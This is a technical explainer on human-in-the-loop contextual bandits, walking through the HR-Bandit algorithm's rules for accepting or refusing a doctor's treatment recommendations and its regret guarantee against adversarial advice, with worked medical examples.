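# Human-in-the-loop bandits: using a human's recommendations with a guarantee against bad advice

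## What problem does a learner face when a human offers recommendations?

In a human-in-the-loop bandit, an algorithm makes the same kind of decision many times and learns from the results, while a person recommends what to do. For example, patients with high blood pressure come to a clinic one after another, and each needs one of several treatments. The algorithm picks a treatment, records how the patient does, and uses the record when the next patient comes. It starts with no record and can only find out what works by trying it, so some early patients get a worse treatment than the clinic could have given them. A doctor at the clinic who has seen hundreds of such patients could have prevented some of those failures. But the doctor may also be mistaken, careless or, in the worst case, working against the patients.

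The task is to design an algorithm that benefits from the doctor's good recommendations and suffers no lasting harm from bad ones. *HR-Bandit* (Cao, Gao and Keyvanshokooh, 2025) proposes one for clinics of this kind. It builds on an algorithm that works without a doctor, which this report describes first.

### Bandits and regret

Without the doctor, the algorithm faces a bandit problem, in which a learner repeatedly chooses an action and sees only that action's reward. The name comes from a gambler facing several slot machines ("one-armed bandits") that look identical but pay differently (Slivkins, 2019, *Introduction to Multi-Armed Bandits*). The original application was the design of medical trials that produce useful data while harming as few patients as possible. A reward is a number, say 1 if the treatment works and 0 if it fails. In the basic version, each action has a fixed mean reward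 that the learner does not know.

If a patient recovers on treatment A, nobody finds out how that patient would have done on B. The learner therefore has to divide its rounds between exploiting the action that looks best so far and exploring the others, and it earns less reward whenever an action it explores turns out to be worse.

Regret measures that cost. It is the total expected reward lost compared with always taking the best action:

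regret after T rounds = T × (mean reward of the best action) − (sum of the mean rewards of the actions chosen)

Suppose treatment A works for 70% of patients and B for 50%. An algorithm treats 100 patients and gives B to 30 of them. Each of those 30 choices lowers the expected number of successes by 0.7 − 0.5 = 0.2, so the regret is 6, meaning six fewer expected successes than if everyone had received A. Regret is calculated from the success rates rather than from each patient's outcome, so choosing B adds 0.2 even when the patient recovers.

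Some regret is unavoidable, because the learner has to try B a few times to find out that it is worse, so what matters is how fast regret grows. Regret is sublinear if it grows more slowly than the number of rounds, so that the average loss per round tends to zero. For example, a learner whose regret after T patients is 2√T has lost 20 after 100 patients, or 0.2 per patient. After 10,000 patients it has lost 200, or 0.02 per patient, and after a million the average is 0.002. An algorithm that keeps giving B to one patient in ten has linear regret, because its average loss stays at 0.02 per patient however long it runs.

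The obvious strategy of always choosing the action with the best average reward so far can have linear regret. The textbook *Foundations of Reinforcement Learning and Interactive Decision Making* (2023) shows this with two actions. The first always gives a reward of 1/2. The second gives 1 with probability 3/4 and otherwise 0, so it is better on average. The learner tries each once. With probability 1/4, the second action gives 0 on its only trial, and the learner never tries it again because the first action's average is always 1/2. From then on, the learner loses an average of 1/4 per round, or 2,500 over 10,000 rounds.

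Adding some random trials fixes this, but even when the amount is well tuned, the regret bound grows like T to the power 2/3, partly because the algorithm keeps trying actions that have already done badly many times. A better method explores actions that have been tried only a few times.

### Confidence intervals and the optimistic choice

To do that, the learner needs a measure of how thin the record is. For each action it computes the average reward so far and puts a confidence interval around it, a range that holds the true mean with high probability. The upper end is the upper confidence bound, or UCB, and the lower end is the lower confidence bound, or LCB. Half the length of the interval is its width. For rewards between 0 and 1, Slivkins uses the width

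√(2 log T / n)

where n is the number of times the learner has tried the action and T is the total number of rounds. With this width, and fewer actions than rounds, all the intervals hold in all the rounds at once with probability at least 1 − 2/T². Because n sits under a square root, the learner needs four times as many trials to halve the width.

The optimistic choice is the action with the highest UCB. Suppose A has worked for 10 of 16 patients and B for 2 of 4. To keep the numbers readable, take the width to be 1/√n (narrower than a proof would allow). The next three rounds might go like this:

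| Round | Interval for A | Interval for B | Optimistic choice | Result |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 10 of 16: 0.38 to 0.88 | 2 of 4: 0.00 to 1.00 | B | fails |
| 2 | 10 of 16: 0.38 to 0.88 | 2 of 5: −0.05 to 0.85 | A | fails |
| 3 | 10 of 17: 0.35 to 0.83 | 2 of 5: −0.05 to 0.85 | B | |

In round 3 the learner picks B although B's average is 0.40 and A's is 0.59. Five trials are too few to rule out that B is the better treatment. If B fails again, its UCB drops to 0.74 and the learner returns to A. If B works, its UCB rises to 0.91 and the learner picks B again.

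An action can have a high UCB because its average is high or because the learner has hardly tried it, and Slivkins notes that either is a good reason to choose it. Choosing the action with the highest UCB can lose a lot of reward only when it also gives the learner useful information. Suppose every interval contains its action's true mean. The best action's true mean is at most its own UCB, which is at most the UCB of the picked action. So the picked action's true mean falls short of the best one by at most its UCB minus its LCB, or twice the width. A large loss is possible only when the interval is wide, and playing the action narrows the interval, so large losses can't continue indefinitely.

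Adding up these losses gives a regret of order √(KT log T) for K actions, and no algorithm can do better than order √(KT) on every problem. *Why Most Optimism Bandit Algorithms Have the Same Regret Analysis* (2025) applies the same reasoning to a large family of methods and traces their guarantees to a single condition, that the width shrinks roughly like one over the square root of the number of trials.

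### When patients differ

In the example so far, one treatment is best for everybody. Real patients differ, and the learner usually has some information about each one before it acts, such as age and test results. This information is called the context. Regret now compares each choice with the best action for that patient.

If the learner treated every combination of age, weight and test results as a separate problem it would never see enough patients of any one kind. The standard remedy is the linear contextual model, which Cao and colleagues also use. It assumes that the mean reward of an action is a weighted sum of the patient's features, with a separate set of unknown weights for each action. For example:

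- mean reward of A = 0.6 − 0.1 × (decades over 50)
- mean reward of B = 0.4 + 0.2 × (1 if the patient smokes, otherwise 0)

A 50-year-old non-smoker does better on A, and a 70-year-old smoker does better on B, each by 0.6 to 0.4. The learner uses least squares to estimate A's weights from the patients who received A, and B's weights from those who received B. Data from each patient on A therefore informs its estimates of A's effect on other patients. This greatly reduces the data needed if the linear assumption is roughly right, but introduces error if it is not.

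Confidence intervals still work, but their width now depends on the patient as well as the action. If x is the list of the patient's features, the width is ρ√(xᵀV⁻¹x). The matrix V summarizes the features of everyone who has had the treatment (it is the identity matrix plus xxᵀ for each of them), and ρ is a multiplier that grows slowly over time. Suppose there are two features, one marking patients under 65 and the other marking patients 65 or over, and that 99 younger patients and no older ones have had treatment A. Then V has 100 and 1 on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere. The width is ρ/10 for a younger patient and ρ for an older one, so if the hundredth patient is the first older one, her interval is ten times as wide as a younger patient's would be.

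This is the optimistic recipe in its general form. Bubeck and Cesa-Bianchi (2012), in *Regret Analysis of Stochastic and Nonstochastic Multi-armed Bandit Problems*, describe it as collecting all the environments that are consistent with the data and then acting as if the most favourable of them were the true one. (In HR-Bandit an action can also include a change to the context itself, such as advice to lower blood sugar. Cao and colleagues call this a recourse. A treatment together with such advice is still one choice with one confidence interval.)

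Optimism leads the learner to explore the treatments and patients it has the least information about. This exploration helps patients in the long run but can harm the current patient. An experienced doctor might have useful advice in these cases.

### Who the human is

In a given round, the human recommends an action, and the learner may play it or refuse it. The learner has no model of how the human chose it. Cao and colleagues stress that their method assumes nothing about the expert's behaviour and uses the expert only as a black box. In their setting, the expert is a doctor who sees the same patient information as the algorithm, so the doctor contributes earlier experience.

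A human who offers recommendations may be a skilled, poor or adversarial adviser. A skilled adviser usually proposes the best action or one close to it. A poor adviser makes many errors, but they are random. An adversarial adviser's proposals may be as harmful as possible and may depend on everything seen so far. Such an adviser could give excellent advice for a year so that the learner follows bad advice the next year, or could be right about easy cases and wrong about the ones that matter.

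Few doctors act as adversaries, but a guarantee that holds against an adversary also holds for every other kind of doctor. Some doctors make errors that are neither random nor malicious, because they follow an outdated guideline, favour a particular manufacturer or consistently misjudge older women. With such a guarantee, nobody has to work out beforehand which sort of error to expect.

The adversary here can propose a bad treatment but cannot change how well it works or falsify the result that the learner sees. Elsewhere in this field, "adversarial" describes problems in which an opponent sets the rewards.

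### Two simple policies and how they fail

The two simplest policies are to follow all of a doctor's recommendations or, to be safe from bad advice, to ignore them all. Suppose again that treatments A and B have success rates of 70% and 50%. In the simulations by Cao and colleagues, the doctor proposes the best action with probability q and otherwise picks at random. At q = 0.9, the doctor picks at random for one patient in ten, and half of those picks are wrong. Each wrong pick lowers the chance of success by 0.2, so a learner that always follows the doctor has an average loss of 0.01 per patient. At q = 0.3 the average loss is 0.07, and with an adversary who always proposes B it is 0.2. A learner that ignores the doctor can use the policy described earlier, which has regret 2√T.

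| Policy | Regret after 100 patients | After 10,000 | After 1,000,000 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Obey a skilled doctor (q = 0.9) | 1 | 100 | 10,000 |
| Obey a poor doctor (q = 0.3) | 7 | 700 | 70,000 |
| Obey an adversarial doctor | 20 | 2,000 | 200,000 |
| Ignore the doctor | 20 | 200 | 2,000 |

Always following the doctor gives linear regret in every row, even when the doctor is skilled, because the doctor's error rate never falls. A learner that ignores the doctor eventually has less regret, but with a skilled doctor it takes 40,000 patients to catch up. Over the first 100 patients, the learner's regret is 20 times what the doctor's would have been.

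These numbers are invented, but something similar happens with real patient records. In *Online Decision Making with High-Dimensional Covariates*, Bastani and Bayati (2019) tested several learners on dosing warfarin, a drug against blood clots. The right dose varies up to tenfold between patients; too little risks a stroke and too much risks internal bleeding. They had records of more than 5,000 patients whose doctors had eventually found the correct dose by adjusting it. They sorted the doses into low, medium and high, and had each learner choose a starting dose using 93 features of the patient. Its only feedback was whether that choice was right. The benchmark was doctors' usual practice of starting everyone on a medium dose.

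The doctors' rule is right for 54% of patients, and it doesn't improve as more patients arrive. For the first 200 patients or so, it beat every learner. The new algorithm then overtook it, and by 5,000 patients its doses were right for about 65% (calculated from the paper's breakdown by dose). The three older algorithms did much worse. One needed more than 1,500 patients to overtake the doctors' rule, and two optimistic ones were still behind it at the end of the data. The doctors' rule also had an advantage that the accuracy figures don't show. It never gave a low dose to a patient who needed a high one, or the reverse, while the new algorithm made one of these errors for about 0.7% of patients.

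How long the doctor stays ahead depends a good deal on the learner, so the figure of 200 will not hold for every algorithm. *Online Learning and Decision-Making under Generalized Linear Model with High-Dimensional Data* (Wang, Wei and Yao, 2018) also used warfarin records, with three doses and 93 features, and its algorithm outperformed the physicians after about 50 patients. In both studies, though, a crude human rule did better at the beginning than learning from scratch, and a learner that ignored the doctor lost that advantage.

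A learner sees only the result of the treatment each patient received, so when it follows the doctor, it does not see what its own choice would have earned. It can compare averages over a trial period of many patients before deciding whether to follow the doctor, but that takes time, and the early patients are the ones the doctor was supposed to help. A trial period is even less useful against an adversary, who can give good advice until it ends.

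### Three aims

Cao and colleagues set three requirements for an algorithm that works with a human. First, good proposals should reduce the loss in the early rounds (a warm start). Second, regret should grow no faster than it would without the human, however bad the proposals are (robustness). Third, the algorithm should need the human only a limited number of times, because it would save a doctor little work if they had to comment on every patient indefinitely.

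Each aim is easy to meet without the others. Following a skilled doctor's recommendations gives a warm start, and ignoring all doctors gives robustness with no human effort. But the algorithm has to meet all the aims together, without prior information about whether the doctor is skilled. HR-Bandit tries to do this by asking for a recommendation only when its own choice is uncertain, and playing it only if it passes two statistical tests.

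Robustness has to hold for every human, whereas a warm start is possible only when the human has useful knowledge. Cao and colleagues make a similar point about experts who choose at random or adversarially. Robustness here limits how fast total regret grows over a long run of patients. An algorithm still satisfies it if a hostile doctor triples its regret, as long as that factor does not grow with the number of patients. It does not guarantee that the algorithm will refuse a bad proposal for a particular patient.

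## How does the learner choose between the human's proposal and its own?

HR-Bandit uses its own record of past patients to calculate one confidence interval for the human's proposal and another for its own optimistic choice. It then uses the two intervals to decide which to play.

In Cao and colleagues' setting, each option pairs a treatment with changes the patient should make, so the learner first needs a way to find a good combination.

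### Choosing a treatment and a change together

A patient can change some features, such as blood sugar or alcohol consumption, but not others, such as age and sex. The learner chooses a treatment and new values for the changeable features, and the linear model from the previous section gives the mean reward at those values. A limit γ on the distance between the old and new values keeps the advice achievable for the patient. Without a limit there would be no best change, because a linear model predicts that twice as much exercise always brings twice the benefit.

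Suppose first that the learner knows the true weights. If it measures distance in the ordinary straight-line way, the best change under a given treatment is

γ × θ / ‖θ‖

where θ is the list of weights that the treatment's model puts on the alterable features, and ‖θ‖ is the length of that list as a vector. To get the benefit of a change, the learner multiplies the change in each feature by its weight and adds up the results. Among all changes of the same size, the total is largest when the change is proportional to the weights, and it then equals γ‖θ‖. The learner works this out for each treatment and picks the treatment with the highest resulting reward.

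Real weights show what the formula does. Cao, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *LIBRA*, a successor to HR-Bandit that takes advice from a language model, fitted linear models to records of patients with type 2 diabetes and high blood pressure. They compared a beta-blocker (114 records) with a combination of three other drugs (63 records), and took diet and physical activity as the alterable features, each measured in standard deviations. With their distance limit of 3, the formula gives these changes:

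| | Beta-blocker | Three-drug combination |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Fall in blood pressure per unit of diet (mmHg) | 2.12 | 2.18 |
| Fall per unit of activity (mmHg) | 0.48 | 1.02 |
| Best change in diet | 2.93 | 2.72 |
| Best change in activity | 0.66 | 1.27 |
| Fall from the best change (mmHg) | 6.5 | 7.2 |

The best changes lower blood pressure by 0.7 mmHg more on the combination than on the beta-blocker. A patient who would do 0.5 mmHg better on the beta-blocker without any changes would therefore do 0.2 mmHg better on the combination after making the best changes. The learner has to choose the treatment and the changes together, because it would sometimes pick the wrong treatment if it chose that first.

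The formula always uses the whole allowance, because in a linear model a longer step in a good direction always adds reward. Cao and colleagues describe the changes as minimal, but they are always as large as γ allows, so the choice of γ matters a lot. A limit of 3 is generous here. If diet scores follow a bell curve, an improvement of 2.93 standard deviations would take someone with an average diet into the top 0.2% of patients.

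The learner can also limit the change to each feature separately. The best change then moves every feature as far as allowed in whichever direction helps, so only the sign of each weight matters. For example, with a limit of 1 on both diet and activity, the learner would recommend a full unit of each with either treatment, even though activity does little for patients on the beta-blocker.

These formulas assume that a patient can change one feature without affecting the others. *The Role of Causality in Algorithmic Recourse* (2026) models the more realistic case where changing one feature also changes others. Suppose each extra unit of activity also improved a patient's diet by half a unit. On the beta-blocker, a unit of activity would then lower blood pressure by 0.48 + 0.5 × 2.12 = 1.54 mmHg, about three times its direct effect, and the best advice would include much more exercise. Cao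 and colleagues suggest other distance measures for correlated features and leave causal models to future work.

### The optimistic choice when the weights are unknown

In practice the learner has to estimate the weights. For each treatment it has a least-squares estimate and a set of other weights that are still plausible given the data. RLinUCB (Recourse Linear UCB), the algorithm that Cao and colleagues use when there is no human, searches over the allowed changes and the plausible weights at the same time, and looks for the pair that gives the highest reward. This amounts to finding the treatment and change with the highest UCB:

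UCB(x, a) = xᵀθ̂ + ρ√(xᵀV⁻¹x)

Here x is the patient's full list of features after the change, θ̂ holds the estimated weights for treatment a, and the square-root term is the width from the previous section.

Optimism affects the lifestyle advice as well as the choice of treatment. Suppose one treatment has estimated weights of 2 for diet and 1 for activity. The learner has seen diet vary a lot, so its plausible weights range only from about 1.8 to 2.2, while those for activity range from 0 to 2. The patient is average on both, and the distance limit is 1. Based on the estimates alone, the best change is 0.89 in diet and 0.45 in activity. The optimistic change is about 0.7 in each, because activity might be almost as effective as diet. The patient therefore exercises more than the estimates alone justify, which gives the learner more information about the effect of exercise.

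This search is harder than the one with known weights because the best change and the most favourable weights depend on each other. In *LIBRA*, Cao and colleagues start from the patient's current features, find the most favourable plausible weights, find the best change for those weights, and repeat. Each step has a closed formula and never lowers the predicted reward, so the result is at least as good as recommending no change, but it may fall short of the true maximum. For straight-line distance, exact polynomial-time methods exist, but they can become impractical when patients have many features.

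An inexact search weakens the theory a little. The previous section's bound on the loss from the optimistic choice relies on that choice having a UCB at least as high as the best action's, which may not be true if the search stops early.

With an exact search, RLinUCB has regret of order d√(KT), ignoring logarithmic factors, where d is the number of features and K is the number of treatments. HR-Bandit uses this algorithm and adds the human's proposals.

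### The rule

Call the learner's optimistic choice U and the human's proposal H. Each is a treatment with a change. For every patient, HR-Bandit does the following:

1. It finds U, and calculates UCB(U) and LCB(U).
2. If UCB(U) − LCB(U) is at most the query threshold Δ, it plays U without asking.
3. Otherwise it asks the human for a proposal H, and calculates H's interval from its own data.
4. It plays H if UCB(H) > LCB(U) and CI(U) < ζ × CI(H), where CI is the width (half the length) of an interval and ζ is the trust parameter. If either condition fails, it plays U.
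5. It observes the reward and updates its estimates for the treatment it played.

The threshold in step 2 makes sense because U can be worse than the best action by at most the length of U's interval, as the previous section showed. When that length is at most Δ, no human proposal can be better than U by more than Δ.

The learner accepts H if UCB(H) > LCB(U), meaning that the best plausible value of H is higher than the worst plausible value of U. H doesn't have to look better than U, as long as the data have not yet ruled it out. If the learner required H to have a higher UCB than U, it would reject every proposal, because U by definition has the highest UCB of any option.

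The condition CI(U) < ζ × CI(H) compares the widths of the two confidence intervals. The learner rejects H if it has already estimated H's reward much more precisely than U's, because playing H would then add too little information.

Most work on algorithms that consult experts handles this choice differently. In "learning to defer", a system chooses between its own prediction and an expert's, usually with a penalty for asking. Asking the expert commits the system to using the answer unchanged. *A Query Is Not a Commitment* (Montreuil, Carlier and colleagues, 2026) lets the system learn to correct the answers. For example, if a weather model always forecasts temperatures that are too high, the system can subtract the usual error. But it still has to choose the expert and the correction before it sees the answer.

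HR-Bandit receives the doctor's proposal, then accepts or rejects the treatment and diet as a pair, so it cannot correct a proposal with the right treatment but the wrong diet. It also learns nothing about the doctor, so one whose last hundred proposals worked faces the same tests as a newcomer. This wastes some information about skilled doctors, but it prevents an adversary from building up trust with good advice and exploiting it later.

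### Three proposals

Suppose ζ = 3 and the learner's own choice U has an estimated mean of 0.60 and a width of 0.20, so its interval runs from 0.40 to 0.80. The interval is 0.40 long, and the learner asks the human if Δ is below that. Here are three proposals the human might make:

| Proposal | Mean and width | Interval | Is its UCB above 0.40? | Is 0.20 below 3 × its width? | Result |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
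| A | 0.35, width 0.15 | 0.20 to 0.50 | Yes | Yes (0.45) | Play A |
| B | 0.30, width 0.05 | 0.25 to 0.35 | No | No (0.15) | Play U |
| C | 0.55, width 0.05 | 0.50 to 0.60 | Yes | No (0.15) | Play U |

The learner accepts A even though A's estimate is 0.25 lower than U's. A's true mean could be 0.50 and U's could be 0.40, so the human could still be right given the data. If the human is wrong, the patient may do worse. The best action's mean could be as high as 0.80 and A's could be as low as 0.20, so playing A could lose as much as 0.60, compared with at most 0.40 for U.

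B is demonstrably worse than U, because the best value in B's interval is still 0.05 worse than the worst value in U's. The learner can refuse B on the overlap test alone, though B also fails the width test.

C's estimated mean is only 0.05 below U's, and C could well be the best action, as a doctor who proposes it may believe. The learner still rejects the proposal because its estimate of C's mean is already accurate to within 0.05, and another trial would add almost no information.

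So the learner accepts A, which looks bad, and refuses C, which looks good. The number of times it has tried each option explains why. With the simplified width of 1/√n from the previous section, it has tried U 25 times, A about 44 times, and B and C 400 times each. To pass the width test, H must have fewer than ζ² times as many trials as U. For ζ = 3, the limit is 9 × 25 = 225 trials, so A passes easily and C is well over.

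A treatment with little data passes both tests easily, because its wide interval has a high upper end and leaves plenty to learn. At the start, every treatment has a wide interval, so the learner accepts almost any proposal. A skilled doctor can therefore help the first patients, for whom the learner's own choice is little better than a guess, but a bad doctor can also harm them, because the tests only begin to protect patients once there are data.

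The overlap test can also accept a proposal that the data already show is worse. Suppose the doctor and the learner choose the same treatment, but the learner adds one unit of diet improvement and the doctor adds none. The data put the value of that unit between 1.8 and 2.2, but the estimate of the treatment's basic effect could be off by 5 in either direction. The intervals for the two options are then each about 10 long and mostly overlap, so the doctor's version passes. Yet it is worse by at least 1.8, because any error in the basic effect is the same for both. A test on the difference between the two options would detect this, but HR-Bandit computes a separate interval for each option and only checks whether they overlap.

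### Why the learner refuses a familiar proposal

The width test is needed, even though it seems perverse when it rejects C, because the overlap test alone can let the learner play a worse treatment indefinitely. Suppose U's true mean is 0.70 and C's is 0.55, and the human proposes C for every patient. With only the overlap test, the learner would accept C each time, because the results would narrow C's interval around 0.55, which is above U's lower end of 0.40. U's interval would not change, because nobody would receive U, so the learner would keep asking about U and playing C. It would lose 0.15 per patient, or 1,500 over 10,000 patients. This can happen even if the human isn't hostile, for example if a doctor always prescribes the same familiar drug.

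With the width test, the learner refuses C and plays U, which narrows U's interval, and it learns whether U is better. It accepts a proposal only when the proposal's own interval is wide enough for the trial to be informative, so it cannot keep accepting a bad proposal indefinitely. The proof that an adversarial human cannot ruin the result depends on this.

In *LIBRA*, Cao and colleagues drop both tests. Their learner asks the language model whenever U's interval is longer than Δ, and then plays whatever the model proposes. They state that it never does worse than a learner without the language model, and that the number of questions grows only like the square of log T. Neither statement is true if the language model proposes C every time. The learner then plays only C, which does not narrow U's interval, so it asks about every patient and loses 0.15 on each. The proofs mistakenly assume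 that the learner plays U after each question, which would narrow U's interval, when it actually plays the language model's proposal.

In HR-Bandit, the learner may still accept C after refusing it. If the learner gives U to 20 more patients and U's average stays at 0.60, U's width falls to just under 0.15 and C passes the width test. U's interval is then about 0.30 long, so the learner will still ask about U only if Δ is smaller than that.

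The width test also limits how much a perfect doctor can help. Suppose C is the best action and the doctor proposes it for every patient. Once C has nine times as many trials as U, the learner gives U to about one patient in ten and C to the rest. This continues until U's UCB falls below C's and C becomes the learner's own choice, or until U's interval is so short that the learner stops querying the doctor. Until then, the patients who receive U get a worse treatment than the doctor recommended, because the learner cannot distinguish this doctor from one who is always wrong about C.

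### What Δ and ζ control

The query threshold Δ determines when the learner queries the human. With a higher Δ, the learner queries less often and stops sooner. If Δ exceeds the length of the longest interval, the learner never queries and is identical to RLinUCB. Halving Δ means the learner needs about four times as many trials of an action before it plays that action without querying. At Δ = 0, it queries the human about every patient but can still reject the recommendation.

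A good value of Δ depends on how good the human's proposals are. In their analysis, Cao and colleagues set Δ equal to the expertise gap η, the most reward per round that the human's proposals can lose compared with the best action. If the doctor's proposals can lose up to 0.1 and U can lose at most 0.1, there is little reason to prefer the doctor. But η is rarely known in advance, and a clinic that overestimates its doctors' skill will set Δ too low and ask them more often than necessary.

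The trust parameter ζ determines which proposals the learner accepts once it has asked. At ζ = 5 it would accept C, because 0.20 is less than 5 × 0.05 = 0.25. At ζ = 1 it would refuse even A, because it would accept only proposals whose intervals are wider than U's. It refuses B at any ζ, because B fails the overlap test. A very large ζ in effect removes the width test, and the learner could then keep playing C for a very long time. This risk appears in the worst-case regret bound as a factor of 1 + ζ.

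Cao and colleagues describe ζ as the degree of trust in the human, and a higher value does make sense for a doctor with a good record. But someone has to choose ζ beforehand, and the learner never adjusts it based on how the doctor's proposals turn out. A higher ζ only lets the learner give more patients treatments it already has reliable estimates for, while its estimate for its own choice is still uncertain. It doesn't make the learner treat the doctor's judgement as evidence that a treatment is good.

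## Why can an adversarial human not ruin the result?

A hostile doctor can get HR-Bandit to play a bad treatment, but the algorithm gains data on that treatment each time, and once it has enough, it rejects the recommendation. Cao and colleagues prove that this limits regret after T patients to order d√(KT) with high probability, ignoring logarithmic factors, whatever the human proposes. Here d is the number of features and K is the number of treatments. RLinUCB, which has no human, has a regret bound of the same order.

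The proof bounds the loss on each patient by a multiple of the width of the confidence interval for the option that patient received, then shows that the sum of these widths grows slowly. It assumes that every interval contains its true mean, which must be justified separately because a hostile human influences which data the learner collects.

### The loss on one patient

Suppose all the intervals hold, and the learner accepts the human's proposal H instead of its own optimistic choice U. The loss is the best option's true mean minus H's true mean. The learner knows neither, but the best option's mean is at most UCB(U), because U has the highest UCB of all, and H's mean is at least LCB(H). So

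loss ≤ UCB(U) − LCB(H)

This could still be very large, since nothing so far prevents H from being far below U. The overlap test does. H passed it, so UCB(H) > LCB(U). Adding the length of U's interval, 2CI(U), to both sides gives UCB(H) + 2CI(U) > UCB(U), and therefore

loss < UCB(H) + 2CI(U) − LCB(H) = 2CI(U) + 2CI(H)

The best option's value is no higher than the top of U's interval, and H's value is no lower than the bottom of H's interval. The two intervals overlap, so the distance from the top of U's to the bottom of H's is at most the sum of their lengths.

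The term 2CI(U) may not shrink while the learner plays H, but the width test removes it. H passed that test too, so CI(U) < ζ × CI(H), and

loss < 2(1 + ζ) × CI(H)

The bound now depends only on the option the learner plays, and playing that option makes the bound smaller. If the learner plays U instead, the loss is at most 2CI(U), as it would be without a human. So for every patient, the loss is at most 2(1 + ζ) times the width of the confidence interval for the option that patient received.

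The bound is loose for proposal A from the previous section, which could lose at most 0.60. The lengths of the two intervals, 0.40 and 0.30, add up to 0.70. With ζ = 3, the final bound is 8 × 0.15 = 1.20, but rewards lie between 0 and 1, so the loss can't exceed 1. The final bound is of little use for this patient, but it shrinks as the learner gives A to more people.

None of these steps depends on how the human chose H, so the human may know the algorithm, the full history and even the true means. The steps don't depend on the query threshold Δ either, because a learner that doesn't ask plays U. The argument does need an exact search for U, which Cao and colleagues assume. A search that always fell short by 0.01 could add 0.01 to the loss on every patient, with or without a human.

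### Why the widths add up slowly

In a bandit without contexts, an action's width after n plays is c/√n for some number c. If the learner plays the action N times, the widths add up to at most

c × (1 + 1/√2 + 1/√3 + … + 1/√N) < 2c√N

After 100 plays the total is below 20c, and after 10,000 it is below 200c. When K actions share T rounds, the total is largest if each action gets T/K rounds, and even then it is at most 2c√(KT). A hostile human can influence how the rounds are divided but can't push the total above this bound.

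With contexts, each proposal can combine a treatment with a different set of lifestyle changes. In the linear model, a treatment has only d unknown weights, and every patient who receives it provides some information about them, whatever the combination. If every combination were a separate action instead, the human would never run out of unfamiliar ones. The elliptical potential lemma uses this shared information to limit how often the learner can encounter a wide interval. *Foundations of Reinforcement Learning and Interactive Decision Making* presents the lemma as a generalization of the sum above.

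The width for a patient with features x is ρ√(xᵀV⁻¹x), where V summarizes everyone who has had the treatment. Write s for xᵀV⁻¹x, the square of the width without its multiplier ρ. After treating the patient, the learner adds xxᵀ to V. This changes the determinant of V, which measures how much information the learner has in total, in a simple way:

new determinant = old determinant × (1 + s)

In the first section's example, V had 100 and 1 on its diagonal after 99 younger patients and no older ones. The determinant of a diagonal matrix is the product of its diagonal entries, here 100. If the next patient is older, s is 1 and the determinant doubles to 200. If the next patient is younger, s is 0.01 and the determinant rises to 101. The determinant therefore grows more when the interval is wider.

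The determinant can grow only by a limited amount. If each list of features has length at most 1, each patient adds at most 1 to the sum of V's diagonal. That sum starts at d, so after T patients it is at most d + T. For a given sum, the determinant is largest when the information is spread evenly over all d directions, so it is at most (1 + T/d)ᵈ.

With two features and 1,000 patients, for example, the determinant is at most 501², or about 251,000. Each patient with s of at least 0.1 multiplies the determinant by at least 1.1, and 131 such patients would take it past that limit. So there can be at most 130 of them, whatever the human proposes, and at most 275 among a million patients.

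The general statement follows by taking logarithms. The sum of log(1 + s) over all patients on a treatment is at most d log(1 + T/d). For s between 0 and 1, s is at most 2 log(1 + s), so

sum of s ≤ 2d log(1 + T/d)

(If the lists of features are longer than 1, s can exceed 1. Cao and colleagues pass over this case, but it changes only the constants.)

The regret bound needs the sum of √s, not of s. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, the sum of T numbers is at most the square root of T times the sum of their squares. Each of the K treatments has its own V, so the squares add up to at most 2dK log(1 + T/d). Multiplying by ρ turns the sum of √s into the sum of widths, and multiplying again by 2(1 + ζ) gives the robustness guarantee:

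regret ≤ 2(1 + ζ) × ρ × √(2dKT log(1 + T/d))

Here ρ is the multiplier's value at the end of the run. It grows like √d, ignoring logarithmic factors. Multiplying this by the √d from the square root gives an order of d√(KT).

Without a human, the same steps give a factor of 2 in place of 2(1 + ζ). Cao and colleagues' bound for RLinUCB omits this 2, which seems to be a mistake. The 2 is needed because the optimistic weights can differ from the estimate by up to ρ in one direction and the true weights by up to ρ in the other, so the loss can be twice the width.

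The same two steps appear in *Accelerating Linear Bandits with Persistent Candidate Sets* (2026), where the learner sees only some of the available actions in each round. This restriction adds a separate term to the regret for rounds in which the learner sees no action worth playing, whereas in HR-Bandit's bound the human multiplies the whole regret by 1 + ζ.

### Intervals that hold whatever the human proposes

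A textbook confidence interval assumes a number of trials fixed in advance. Here the human sees the results so far and influences what the learner tries next, which can bias the recorded results even if each one is genuine.

Slivkins gives a small example of a choice that depends on past rewards. Suppose a treatment works for half of all patients. The learner gives it to two patients, gives it to a third only if it failed for both, and then never uses it again. If both fail, which has probability 1/4, the third patient brings the average up to 1/3 or leaves it at 0. Otherwise the average stays at 1/2 or 1. The expected average is 13/24, or about 0.54, although the true rate is 0.50. A human who steers the learner this way makes the treatment look better than it is, and the opposite rule would make it look worse. Given enough patients, a human could also keep proposing the treatment until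 the average falls outside an ordinary 95% interval, then stop.

For bandits without contexts, Slivkins solves this with an imaginary tape for each action, which lists all its rewards in advance. The learner reads the nth entry when it plays the action for the nth time. The human can influence how far the learner reads but not what is on the tape, so it is enough that the average of the first n entries is within its interval for every n up to T. With K actions there are only KT such averages, and slightly wider intervals make it unlikely that any average falls outside its interval.

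In the linear model, the human also influences which features go with each reward, because a proposal includes changes to the patient's features. The error in the estimated weights then depends on a mixture of past random errors, and the human can choose the proportions after seeing the earlier ones. Abbasi-Yadkori, Pál and Szepesvári (2011), in *Improved Algorithms for Linear Stochastic Bandits*, list three earlier papers whose proofs went wrong because they overlooked this kind of dependence. Their own bound makes no assumption about how anyone chooses the actions. It requires only that the choice comes before the result, and that the random error in the result averages zero given everything that happened before. (Its tails must also be thin, which is always true if rewards are bounded.)

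Their proof is easiest to follow as a story about gambling. Let η be the random error for a patient, meaning the reward minus its true mean, and let S be the sum of ηx over all patients so far. S is what pulls the least-squares estimate away from the true weights. Now fix any list of numbers ν, and imagine a gambler who starts with 1 and multiplies this fortune, after each patient, by

exp(η × νᵀx − ½(νᵀx)²)

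If the errors have thin tails and are suitably scaled, the expected value of this factor is at most 1 for every x. The human sets the size of the gambler's bet by choosing x, but no bet makes the fortune grow on average. The probability that the fortune ever reaches 1/δ is therefore at most δ. Otherwise, the gambler could come out ahead on average by stopping when the fortune reaches 1/δ.

This holds for each ν separately. To cover all of them, the proof averages the fortunes over values of ν drawn from a bell curve. The averaged fortune has a closed formula:

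exp(½ SᵀV⁻¹S) / √(det V)

It also starts at 1 and has a probability of at most δ of ever reaching 1/δ. So with probability at least 1 − δ, in all rounds at once,

SᵀV⁻¹S ≤ 2 log(√(det V) / δ)

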